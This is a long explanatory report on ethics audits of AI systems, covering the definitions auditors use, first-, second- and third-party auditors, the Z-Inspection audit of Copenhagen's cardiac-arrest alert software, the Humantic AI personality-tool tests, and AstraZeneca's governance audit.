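# Ethics audits of AI systems: scope, auditors, evidence and limits

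## What an ethics audit of an AI system is

An ethics audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated ethical criteria, and it produces documented findings. Auditors might examine whether a hiring tool treats older applicants fairly, or whether patients ranked low by a hospital's software can find out why and object. The organisation whose system or practices they examine is called the auditee.

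People have audited financial accounts for centuries, but they have called examinations of AI systems "audits" for little more than a decade. Financial auditing led people to expect that an auditor is independent and follows settled rules, and that the audited organization must open its records. Most AI audits meet only some of these expectations, and much of the argument in the field is about which ones an examination can fail to meet and still count as an audit.

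### From training data to decision

Most of the systems that auditors have examined so far use machine learning. Developers collect records of past cases, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit those records, instead of writing the rules for judging a case themselves. For example, the records might include each defendant's age, earlier arrests, and whether they later reoffended. In practice, the last item records whether police arrested them again, which is not quite the same. Given a new defendant, the model returns a score, perhaps between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance of reoffending. Someone must choose the threshold above which the tool flags a person as high risk, and a judge must decide what to do about the flag. Different people may be responsible for the score, the threshold and the decision.

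Any such tool makes two kinds of mistake. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 reoffend.

| | Flagged as high risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Did not reoffend | 80 (false positives) | 720 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person the tool flags who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a reoffender it does not flag. True positives and true negatives are the cases it gets right. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-reoffenders it does not flag, here 720 of 800, or 90%. The base rate is the share of the whole group who reoffend, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%.

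The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, which is easy to overlook. In the table, two flags in three are correct (160 of 240). If the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used on a group in which only 50 people in 1,000 reoffend, it would flag 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950, so fewer than one flag in three would be correct. An auditor who reported only the 90% specificity would be accurate in both cases but would tell a flagged person very little. Lowering the threshold catches more reoffenders but also produces more false alarms, and the data alone are not enough to decide which mistake is worse.

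Chatbots return text instead of scores, so their auditors must first decide which answers count as errors. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, describes one way to do this in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). Metaxa's group collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about US abortion law and compared them with the law itself. Accuracy averaged about 78% but was much lower in states with more restrictions, at 44% in North Dakota compared with 99% in Vermont.

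### Three definitions of an audit

All the main definitions call for something to measure the system against. They part ways over independence and over what the exercise is for.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 152 people in and around the field. It defines an AI auditor broadly, as someone who evaluates a system "according to a specific set of criteria" and gives findings and recommendations to the auditee, the public, or another body such as a regulator. A company's own team can meet this definition. The paper argues for independent audits as a policy, but its definition does not require independence.

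*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations". Its open or implied aim is accountability, meaning that the result should feed into a judgement that has consequences. "Independent" means that the assessors are operationally separate from the engineers who built the system, though they may work for the same company. The expectations can be anything from a list of principles to a numerical threshold. The definition excludes a good deal of academic work, such as studies of fairness in the abstract and tests on models that the researchers trained themselves, with no real product in view.

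The most recent of the three definitions comes from *Auditing AI* (2026), a short open-access book by the Marquand House Collective, eleven authors from computing, law, policy, social science and journalism. The book defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system (quoted in Diakopoulos, *Auditing AI Behavior*, 2026). Unlike the other two definitions, this one mentions rigour. It does not mention independence or accountability, though the collective cares about both.

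Matias and Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, differ in how broadly they use the word "audit". *Book: Auditing AI* (Matias, 2026) presents the volume as an introduction to AI evaluation in general, for anyone who wonders whether software does what they expect. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that an AI audit means probing a system without direct access to its internals. A hospital that tests its own software with full access to the code would fit Matias's description but not Metaxa's.

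### What the word "ethics" adds

In the standard account, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) describes a structured process in which an auditor checks whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with principles or norms. The process concerns what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law. The auditor can take the principles from published guidelines or from the organisation's own list. Mökander and colleagues therefore accept that an ethics audit is not morally good in itself. Its worth depends on the values that go into it and on the sincerity of the people who act on it.

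Principles must become criteria before anyone can audit against them. A criterion is a statement precise enough for an auditor to judge whether the auditee meets it. For example, the principle "Respect patients' autonomy" could become the criterion "Every patient whom the system ranks can obtain a written reason within ten days."

An ethics audit of an AI system differs from both a financial audit and a business ethics audit. Financial auditors check a company's statements against its records under their profession's settled accounting rules, and the company must give them the data. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern history of this practice from 1844, when the British Parliament required directors to issue audited statements to investors. Ethics auditors of AI seldom have settled rules or a right to the data. Costanza-Chock and colleagues found few widely adopted standards,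 and Metaxa notes that outside auditors typically work without the auditee's consent. A business ethics audit covers a firm's overall conduct, including its code of conduct, its handling of gifts and bribes, and its treatment of whistleblowers. Such an audit of a bank could be thorough without examining the model that scores loan applicants.

A bias audit is narrower than an ethics audit. It measures whether a system's results differ between groups of people, and New York City requires one for certain hiring tools. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts a case that shows how much the findings can depend on what auditors compare. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future costs, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with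 comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Researchers calculated in 2019 that a measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who had only checked predicted costs against actual costs for each group might well have passed the system. The researchers instead compared the groups on illness, which the algorithm had not been asked to predict. An ethics audit would examine whether cost was a defensible thing to predict.

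Audits differ from the remaining related practices in their timing and in what they produce. An impact assessment forecasts a system's effects, usually before anyone uses it, whereas auditors examine what an organisation has built or done, and may check an earlier forecast against events. Certification produces an official document in which a third party attests to a certain status. Mökander and colleagues note that an audit can supply the basis for a certificate but need not lead to one. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, likewise treats audits, impact and risk assessments, and pre-release certifications as different types of evaluation. Research ethics review is less closely related to auditing, because a committee decides in advance whether a study on human participants may go ahead and is concerned with those participants. A company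 that buys and deploys a finished product may never come before such a committee.

These categories overlap. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) use a list of five types of AI audit: compliance, ethics-based, empirical, technical and data audits. They class their own method, a set of interviews and ratings for projects that promise to serve the public interest or sustainability, as broadly ethics-based, with empirical and technical elements.

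### Two cases at the edge

Suppose the engineers who built a hiring model test it for gender bias before release and write up their findings. Costanza-Chock and colleagues could count this as an audit, provided the engineers used specific criteria. Birhane and colleagues would not, because the engineers built the model they assessed, but they would count the same tests as an audit if a separate department ran them. Diakopoulos makes roughly the same distinction and suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" for a product team's check on itself.

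Amazon's case is harder to classify. The company made headlines in 2018 because it had abandoned a potential hiring algorithm after an internal review found that the algorithm discriminated against women. Costanza-Chock and colleagues list this as an example of an internal audit. Whether it meets the stricter test depends on who reviewed the algorithm and whom they reported to, which is hard to establish from outside. For ethical questions, the stricter test still seems better, because engineers who chose a design are badly placed to judge whether they should have chosen it.

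A journalist's investigation is the opposite borderline case, since it is independent but uninvited. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants at a higher rate than white ones. These errors are the false positives in the table above, counted separately for each group. According to *Auditer l'IA* (Guillaud, 2026), a French review of the Marquand House Collective's book, the Collective treparts the investigation as a model audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also call it an audit. The comparison alone is a bias audit. To be an ethics audit, it would need further criteria, such as whether defendants can contest a score or whether courts should use one at all.

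A reporter might put five questions to a chatbot and print the worst answer. The reporter is independent, has a named target and an obvious expectation, and wants the company to answer for the result. Birhane and colleagues' definition would seem to count this as an audit. The Marquand House Collective's definition is better here because it would exclude the exercise, since five questions are neither rigorous nor systematic.

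### Who audits, and what they examine

Costanza-Chock and colleagues classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. The auditee examines itself in a first-party audit and hires a contractor to do it in a second-party audit. A third-party auditor is an outsider who has no contract with the auditee. In-house auditors can see the code and are well placed to get faults fixed, but their employers rarely publish the results. Journalists, civil society groups and academics can publish, but they are limited to the evidence they can get.

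Other authors classify auditors differently, and the same terms change meaning from paper to paper. Birhane and colleagues call every auditor with a contract "internal", including outside consultancies and even the "independent auditors" required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The same consultancy, on a single contract, could thus be called a second-party auditor, an internal auditor and a third party. Companies can use this ambiguity to their advantage. When pymetrics, which screens job candidates, marketed a study by its own contractors and employees as a third-party audit, researchers objected in an open letter.

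Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, classifies audits along two axes, independence and scope. The broadest distinction in scope is between auditing a system and auditing an organisation's governance. Mökander explains that system auditors feed the system inputs and study its outputs, often without the provider's permission. Governance auditors examine how the organisation trains its staff, assembles its data, tests its models and monitors them after release, and they need the organisation's cooperation for most of this work. Either kind of audit alone can miss a serious fault, because a firm with exemplary procedures can still release a model that discriminates, and a model that passes every test can later develop faults that nobody at the firm is responsible for noticing.

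Kim and colleagues therefore interview people about process and also examine data, models and results. They have tried this combination on a housing assistance tool at a public agency and a document-tagging tool at a private firm. They call it "assurance" and reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment. Many other authors would call the whole exercise an audit, and use "assurance" for the degree of confidence it justifies.

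### Where the practice came from

Ethics audits of AI have a precedent in audit studies, field experiments that social scientists have run since the 1950s. Researchers send out people or applications that differ in a single trait and compare the responses. Mökander recounts one in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Such studies are often meant to expose injustice, while accountants' audits are largely meant to reassure, and Mökander finds the same tension among auditors of AI. In an early computer case, rivals of American Airlines gathered evidence that its booking system, SABRE, favoured American's own flights. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned such "display bias". The term "algorithm audit"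 dates from 2014, when Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms as a research method. Over the same decade more than 75 organisations published ethical guidelines for AI. Mökander and colleagues judged these too vague to guide practice and open to "ethics shopping", in which a firm picks the principles that suit what it already does. Around 2020 attention moved from writing principles to checking conduct against them, and that year Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published a step-by-step framework for audits inside companies.

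## One audit from start to finish

In autumn 2020 Copenhagen's emergency medical service began using software that analyses calls to 112, the European emergency number, and alerts the dispatcher when the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest. A team of philosophers, doctors, lawyers, engineers and others examined the system against the EU's ethics guidelines, using a procedure called Z-Inspection. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes what the team found. The case makes a good worked example because the emergency service had also tested the software in a randomised trial, which is rare for AI systems. Readers can therefore compare the auditors' worries with what happened on real calls.

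### The software and the dispatchers

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions (CPR) while the ambulance is coming. Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, were missing about one arrest in four. They get little practice, since only about 1% of calls are arrests and each dispatcher handles 10 to 20 a year. The caller is never the patient, may be panicking or in another room, and can mistake a dying person's gasps for normal breathing.

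The Danish company Corti built the software using recordings of calls from 2014. One model turns the speech into text. Another estimates, for every second of the call, how likely a cardiac arrest is, based on everything said so far. The estimate goes up if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and goes up again if the caller then mentions blue lips. When the estimate passes a preset threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher should then ask again about consciousness and breathing, but can ignore the alert.

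Some design choices were judgements about which mistakes to accept. An earlier version also used background noise, which can include the gasps that signal a cardiac arrest, but passing buses and scraping chairs set off so many false alarms that the developers limited the software to words. The owners (the team at the emergency service that commissioned the software and supplied the recordings) also accepted more false alarms so that the software would miss few arrests, because they thought a missed arrest far more harmful. The auditors agreed about the relative harm but found no justification for the particular balance.

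### The two studies

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran the software on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014. They used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to identify which calls had concerned an arrest, and 918 were eligible for the comparison. The software flagged 772 of these (84.1%), while the dispatchers had recognised 665 (72.4%). It was also faster, taking a median of 44 seconds against the dispatchers' 54. But its alarms were less often correct than theirs. Arrests were so rare that a specificity of 97.3% still meant about 2,900 false alarms, against 772 correct ones.

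A test on recordings cannot show how dispatchers will respond to an alert, so Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues ran the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The software processed only about three-quarters of the calls the service received, 169,049 in all, because its servers were too small and kept going down. It flagged 5,242 eligible calls, and a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw each alert. The researchers then removed 4,283 calls in which no arrest had occurred and 305 others for reasons such as CPR having begun before the call, which left 654 real arrests.

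Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert (93.1%) and 304 of the 336 for which they did not (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). The alerts did not speed up recognition either, which took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

The software itself performed about as well on live calls as on the recordings. The table compares it with the dispatchers on all the calls it processed, including arrests it failed to flag.

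| | Dispatchers, 2014 | Software, 2014 | Dispatchers, trial period | Software, trial period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 72.4% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Alarms that were correct | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The alerts may still have a modest benefit that the trial did not detect. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect somewhere between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. The researchers planned for 712 arrests, enough to detect a gain of ten points. But only arrests that the software had flagged could enter the trial, and these seem to have been the easier ones, since dispatchers without an alert already recognised 90.5% of them. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. The same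 dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, so anything they learned from the alerts may have helped them on the other calls and narrowed the measured difference.

Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and the service would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. Neither study measured survival. The owners told the auditors that measuring it would have required several emergency centres or about eight years. The trial results appeared in January 2021, when the service had already been using the software for some months.

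### Setting up the audit

Z-Inspection started in late 2018 as a university project. According to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), a group of computer scientists tried to apply the EU guidelines to a real system and found that they could assess its technical properties but not its medical or ethical ones. They brought in other experts and developed a three-phase procedure of set-up, assessment and resolution.

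At the start of set-up, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether any important group will be left out, and how to handle the owner's intellectual property. It also checks for conflicts of interest. In Copenhagen the team excluded Corti for this reason and had no direct contact with the company. Because the auditors signed no confidentiality agreement with Corti, they never saw the details of the model. They could not retrain or test it themselves, but they reproduced the trial's results using anonymised trial data from the owners.

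The exclusion did not apply to the system's owners. Zicari and colleagues call the exercise a self-assessment made jointly by independent experts and the system's "prime stakeholder". Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, who led the work on the software and is first author of both studies, also co-wrote the audit, as did a colleague from the emergency service. The auditors needed them because nobody else could explain how dispatchers used the alerts. Still, the audit's list of motives includes "reputational gains" for the hospital system, so it had an interest in the outcome even if nobody involved was selling anything. In the terms used earlier, the audit falls between first-party and third-party.

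The last part of set-up is deciding what the audit will cover. The team chose to examine the software together with the dispatchers, callers, patients and health service around it. The team did not check whether the system complied with the law, and had no information about the energy used to train it.

### Scenarios and separate reports

The assessment phase starts with scenarios of use. In a series of online workshops, the auditors and the owners went through the system and listed everyone involved and what each person would want from a call. A caller wants easy-to-follow instructions. Paramedics need correct information before they arrive. Relatives want to know that nobody made a mistake, and if the patient dies, they may want to hold the dispatcher, the paramedic or the software responsible. Questions about liability therefore came up early, though no accuracy test would have raised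 them.

The experts then split into four working groups, covering ethics, healthcare, machine learning, and law combined with healthcare. Each group wrote up its concerns in its own words without consulting the others, so that one confident person could not sway everyone. Zicari and colleagues report that finding issues was easy but stopping was difficult. To reach a usable result, the groups had to match every concern to an item in the EU guidelines, and they merged their four lists into one at a joint workshop.

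### The EU guidelines and the ten issues

A High-Level Expert Group on AI set up by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. According to the Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group published a first draft in December 2018 and delivered a revised text in March 2019 after a consultation. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) gives the final publication date as 8 April 2019 and describes the group as independent. The guidelines are not legally binding.

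The guidelines call an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. They are based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. Seven requirements make the principles more practical, and each has sub-requirements, such as "accuracy" under technical robustness. The table lists the requirements next to the ten issues on the auditors' merged list.

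| Requirement | What it asks for | Issues recorded in Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People keep a real role in decisions, and the system respects their rights | Unclear whether dispatchers should follow alerts; unclear whether patients as well as dispatchers were participants in the trial |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, reliable and hard to attack | False alarms could harm other patients; possible cyberattacks; unclear whether the software is a medical device and whether anyone had properly assessed its safety |
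| Privacy and data governance | Personal data are protected and of good quality | Unclear who can see information that identifies callers |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand the system's outputs | Nobody can interpret the alerts |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system works for everyone, and those affected have a say | Training data may not cover different languages and accents; the trial lacked a diverse group of patients and dispatchers |
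| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits society and spares the environment | Unclear what the software adds |
| Accountability | Someone is answerable, and people who suffer harm can seek redress | None |

The empty last row is odd because the auditors discussed accountability at length and pointed out that an injured patient would find it very hard to prove a fault in software whose workings are a trade secret. They did not keep this point as a separate issue. Zicari and colleagues concede that the mapping sacrifices "some ethical nuance" in return for a common language, and here it seems to have left out accountability altogether.

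Some of the issues are open factual questions, such as who has access to callers' data. Others concern how the owners behaved. For example, the regional ethics committee had waived ethical approval for the trial, and only the dispatchers gave written consent. The auditors asked whether a formal ethical review, or deferred or surrogate consent on behalf of patients, would have been better.

The auditors' reasoning about language is plausible, but their evidence is thin. The owners reported in a workshop that the software missed more cardiac arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. This would be expected of a model trained on Danish, and since several dispatchers speak English or German, the software may do worse than the people it is supposed to help. But the auditors also recorded a report that Swedish and English speakers were "well represented" in the data, and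 they gave no error rates by language. They also suspected a bias towards older men, but questioned whether it was a bias, since older men are the most common cardiac arrest patients.

Comparing the software with dispatchers can change how serious such an issue looks. The owners also reported that the software missed more arrests when the caller was not with the patient. The 2014 recordings show the same pattern, but it is stronger among dispatchers. Of the 44 arrests Blomberg and colleagues list in which the caller could not get to the patient, the software flagged 19 and dispatchers recognised 11. The software's weakness with these callers is therefore not in itself an argument against using it. Nobody has published the equivalent figures for language, where they would matter most.

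### How a missing explanation became an ethical finding

The issue of uninterpretable alerts began as a technical observation. The software uses deep neural networks, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow, and its alerts appear without a reason or confidence level.

The scenarios showed how this affects a dispatcher. Suppose a caller says that her husband has collapsed but is breathing, and an alert appears. He may be gasping because of a cardiac arrest, or he may be breathing normally and the alert is false, as four in five are. The dispatcher cannot see which words triggered the alert and has seconds to decide. If she ignores the alert and the patient dies, she will have to justify her decision, even though the software gave her nothing to base it on.

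On this view, the missing explanation is an ethical matter because it leaves a person responsible for a choice she has no means of making well. The auditors added that nobody had told dispatchers about the value judgements behind the design, such as the preference for false alarms over missed arrests. They filed the issue under the principle of explicability, the requirement of transparency and the sub-requirement of explainability. They also noted that explainability might conflict with accuracy, since interpretable models may perform worse.

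The audit's next step, explaining why the alerts had made so little difference in the trial, is weaker. The auditors offered several hypotheses that still needed checking. Dispatchers might distrust the alerts, overlook them, or be tired of false alarms, or the alert might be badly designed. Yet by the end of the same paper the auditors treat distrust as a fact, and their first recommendation states that the trial "showed an important lack of trust". The trial did not measure trust. It recorded 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert, and Blomberg and colleagues inferred that dispatchers were not complying. They suggested more training and fewer false alarms. If false alarms are the main cause, explanations might do little good.

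A year later, members of the team returned to the question in *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which compares two futures for the software. In the first, the software stays as it is, and the case for using it rests entirely on further trials showing that it works for the whole population, including speakers of minority dialects. In the second, the screen highlights the words that contributed most to the alert, so that the dispatcher can weigh them. Amann and colleagues lean towards the second but acknowledge its problems. The highlighting would come from a separate program that only approximates the model and can be wrong, and in some experiments explanations have made it harder for people to notice a system's errors. They also argue that a dispatcher who can only obey or ignore an alert is not receiving support for a decision, so without explanations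 the software is closer to making the decision itself. This argument holds whether or not distrust contributed to the trial's result.

### The recommendations and what became of them

In the resolution phase the auditors advise the owners. The 2021 paper gives five preliminary recommendations:

1. Help dispatchers understand the alerts, for example by showing which words counted most.
2. Train the software on data that represent the population better, or warn dispatchers when a call is unlike the data it was trained on.
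3. Involve future patients and callers in redesigning the system.
4. Study how the questions that dispatchers ask affect the software's accuracy.
5. Ask the authorities whether the software needs the CE marking that the EU requires for medical devices, which it did not have.

Fifth, Zicari and colleagues conclude that independent experts should be able to assess such a system before anyone deploys it. This conclusion is the easiest to act on and perhaps the most awkward, because the service was already using the software on every call.

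There appears to be no public record of what the emergency service did with this advice. The 2021 paper describes the assessment as ongoing and leaves checking claims against evidence for a later step. The 2022 paper follows up only on the question of explanations. The owners were not obliged to respond. Vetter and colleagues describe Z-Inspection as "voluntary, non-binding" and say that they made all their assessments together with the systems' owners. They compare their role to that of scientific peer reviewers and admit that the problem of getting owners to act on recommendations is still unsolved. DataEthics.eu's *How to use the EU's trustworthy AI guidelines in practice* also stresses that the Copenhagen assessment was neither a certificate nor a green light. The auditors had set out to ask whether the system was trustworthy, but they delivered a list of concerns and advice without a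 verdict.

### Fifty issues in Brescia

The procedure was harder to apply in a larger case. *Assessing Trustworthy AI in Times of COVID-19* (Allahabadi, Amann and colleagues, 2022) examines software at a public hospital in Brescia, Italy, that scores the lung damage visible in a COVID-19 patient's chest X-ray. Radiologists there scored every such X-ray by hand during the first wave, and engineers at the local university built the software to support them. The pandemic raised the question of whether to compare the software with a rested specialist or with the exhausted doctors actually on duty, which had not come up in the Copenhagen case. Allahabadi and colleagues favour the second comparison, which makes it easier for the software to count as an improvement.

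More than 40 experts in eight working groups raised over 50 issues. Merging their lists by hand was too much work for one person. Vetter and colleagues recount that the team first tried sorting the issues by EU requirement, but different groups had filed similar concerns under "vastly different" requirements. The team then wrote a program that grouped issues whose descriptions had similar meanings, and representatives of the working groups used these groupings to agree on a final list.

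Vetter and colleagues regard such differences as a strength, because experts from different fields see different sides of a problem. That is fair when the aim is to find problems, but it also means that the requirement assigned to an issue depends partly on who assigned it. Readers would therefore learn little from counting issues per requirement or comparing two systems by those counts. For the same reason, another team might well have filled the accountability row that was left empty in Copenhagen.

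### Later uses

By 2023 the group had assessed five systems: the ones in Copenhagen and Brescia, a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease, one that helps dermatologists judge skin lesions, and one that monitors heathland from satellite images. The dermatology tool was still at the design stage, and a disagreement between two experts led its owners to reconsider its main goal. This is better evidence of influence than anything on record from Copenhagen, and the reason may be that the tool was still easy to change. The group was also running a pilot with the Dutch government that combined Z-Inspection with an assessment of fundamental rights.

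Medical papers still cited the Copenhagen system in 2025. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) uses it as an example of a tool that offers no explanations, and a review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025), cites the test on 108,607 calls in discussing how machine learning could help dispatchers. Neither paper repeats the audit. It is harder to establish whether anyone took a new system through all three phases of Z-Inspection in 2025 or 2026.

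## Scope: what is examined and what is left out

An audit's scope is the system, uses, period, people and questions it covers. The Copenhagen team, for example, chose to leave out legal compliance. Readers who do not know the scope cannot judge how far to rely on a clean result.

### What auditors have to decide

The first decision in setting an audit's scope is what to examine. Mökander and colleagues note that the object can be a person, an organisational unit or a technical system. In practice, auditors of AI mostly choose between a model, an application (the product someone builds around one or more models, including its screens, thresholds and instructions) and a whole organisation. Examining only one part can mislead. *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2021) describes an employer that uses one program to find and contact candidates and another to rank their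 résumés. Removing gender bias from the ranking program does little good if the first program seldom contacts women.

The same product can also have several uses. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate people's personalities from their résumés and online profiles. Recruiters and sales teams both use them. An error that leads a salesperson to write an email in the wrong tone could lead a recruiter to reject an applicant.

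Findings also need a version and a date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a company can change how its product behaves without changing the model, by relaxing a filter, connecting a new tool or sending some users to a different model. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, also ask auditors to say what would make their results obsolete. They scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 0 to 2 for how fully each explained its context. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated but only 0.56 for stating assumptions.

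It is easy to leave people out when deciding whom an audit should consider. Rhea and colleagues tested the two products on 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, with an average age of 26, so their results may not hold for older applicants or other occupations. A list of applicants would also have left out a referee whose contact details were on one student's résumé. Humantic AI linked the referee's email address to the student's LinkedIn profile.

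The timing of an audit affects what auditors can see. Before release, they can still prevent harm, but they have to guess how people will use the system. After release, they can observe its real effects, either in a single audit or through continuous monitoring.

Finally, someone must have the power to change the scope. Rhea and colleagues set out to test whether scores were stable, but noticed that Humantic AI often produced the same profile from a résumé containing a LinkedIn address as from the LinkedIn page itself. They then tested résumés that were blank except for an email address, and found that Humantic AI permanently tied email addresses to LinkedIn profiles and that its opt-out form did not seem to work. They were free to pursue this problem because they had no contract with the company. It had offered to collaborate a week into the audit, but the researchers declined, giving up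 a chance to see the underlying data. Brundage and colleagues want auditors under contract to have the same freedom to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

### One hiring tool, three findings

The Humantic AI results show how much an audit's findings depend on its scope. Rhea and colleagues compared how the product ranked the same students under different conditions. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. They treated 0.90 as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

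| Scope | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Does a résumé score the same as a PDF and as a Word file? | Yes, nearly: correlations of 0.982 to 0.998 |
| Résumé with a link | Does adding a LinkedIn address leave the scores alone? | No: correlations of 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Fitness for hiring | Are these scores suitable for choosing employees? | Doubtful: the publisher of DiSC, one of the two personality tests the product imitates, advises against it |

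The runs with and without the link were about four months apart, which complicates the second result. Time alone probably explains little of the difference, because identical résumés submitted 31 days apart still had correlations of at least 0.962.

All three findings are correct, and the vendor could truthfully advertise the first. Crystal failed the file-format test. Some students' "steadiness" scores rose from about 30 to about 60 when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, while others' fell by about half. Rhea and colleagues did not examine who got hired, so even the three scopes together leave out what an applicant would most want to know.

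### The AstraZeneca audit

Before auditing a whole company, someone must decide which of its AI systems to examine. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit in the last quarter of 2021. AstraZeneca had over 76,000 employees and used AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects.

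The baseline was a set of principles the company had published in November 2020. They require its use of data and AI to be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and "human-centric and socially beneficial". A compliance document turned each principle into more concrete statements. The company also wrote an online playbook for staff, set up a board to review high-risk uses, and started an internal advice service.

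The auditors came from a large professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name. The auditors reviewed AstraZeneca's overall structures and processes, then examined selected AI projects in depth. They interviewed managers and developers and read sample documents, but did not examine code, datasets or model outputs. One employee remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi call the firm an independent third party, but this was a second-party audit as this report uses the term, because AstraZeneca hired the firm.

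The two researchers joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people, taking notes instead of recording. The paper discloses that AstraZeneca was funding Mökander's doctorate. The researchers set out to describe the difficulties of auditing, and their study is good evidence about those. It is weak evidence about the benefits, because they did not measure whether the audit changed any AI system.

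One obstacle was that staff disagreed about what counted as AI. The internal audit department feared that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used for years. One manager said, "We are not doing any AI projects." The company listed examples instead of defining AI. A statistical test that an analyst runs on trial data was out of scope, while an automated test that helps assign patients to different arms of a trial was in scope. Staff then rated each system in scope as low, medium or high risk, according to the harm it could do and how far it acted without human judgement.

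Mökander and colleagues have since named three ways of sorting systems: the Switch (in or out), the Ladder (levels of risk) and the Matrix (several dimensions at once). AstraZeneca in effect used a Switch followed by a Ladder. This was practical for a manager with one system to classify, but it did not give the company a full inventory of its AI systems. The auditors therefore depended on the business to pick the projects for in-depth review. This dependence seems the audit's most serious weakness, because a department with something to hide could have put forward a different project.

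Another obstacle was applying one standard to a decentralised company, where each business area ran its own AI governance. The research division built many of its own systems and thought of risk mainly as harm to patients. The commercial division mostly used analytics software and thought of risk in financial or contractual terms. Mökander and Floridi recommend using the same procedure everywhere to check compliance with fixed rules, and letting each area adapt the more open-ended search for risks. This is sensible, but it makes risk findings hard to compare across divisions.

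AstraZeneca's rules called for robust, inclusive training data, but neither its staff nor the auditors could fully see the data behind systems bought from suppliers. If only in-house systems are examined, a company has a reason to outsource its riskiest projects. Mökander and Floridi suggest including ethical criteria in purchasing decisions.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, even without technical tests. It got managers to discuss the principles with their teams, although some interviewees worried that preparing for the audit had become the goal. During the audit, parts of the company still did not know the compliance document existed.

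### Models without a single use

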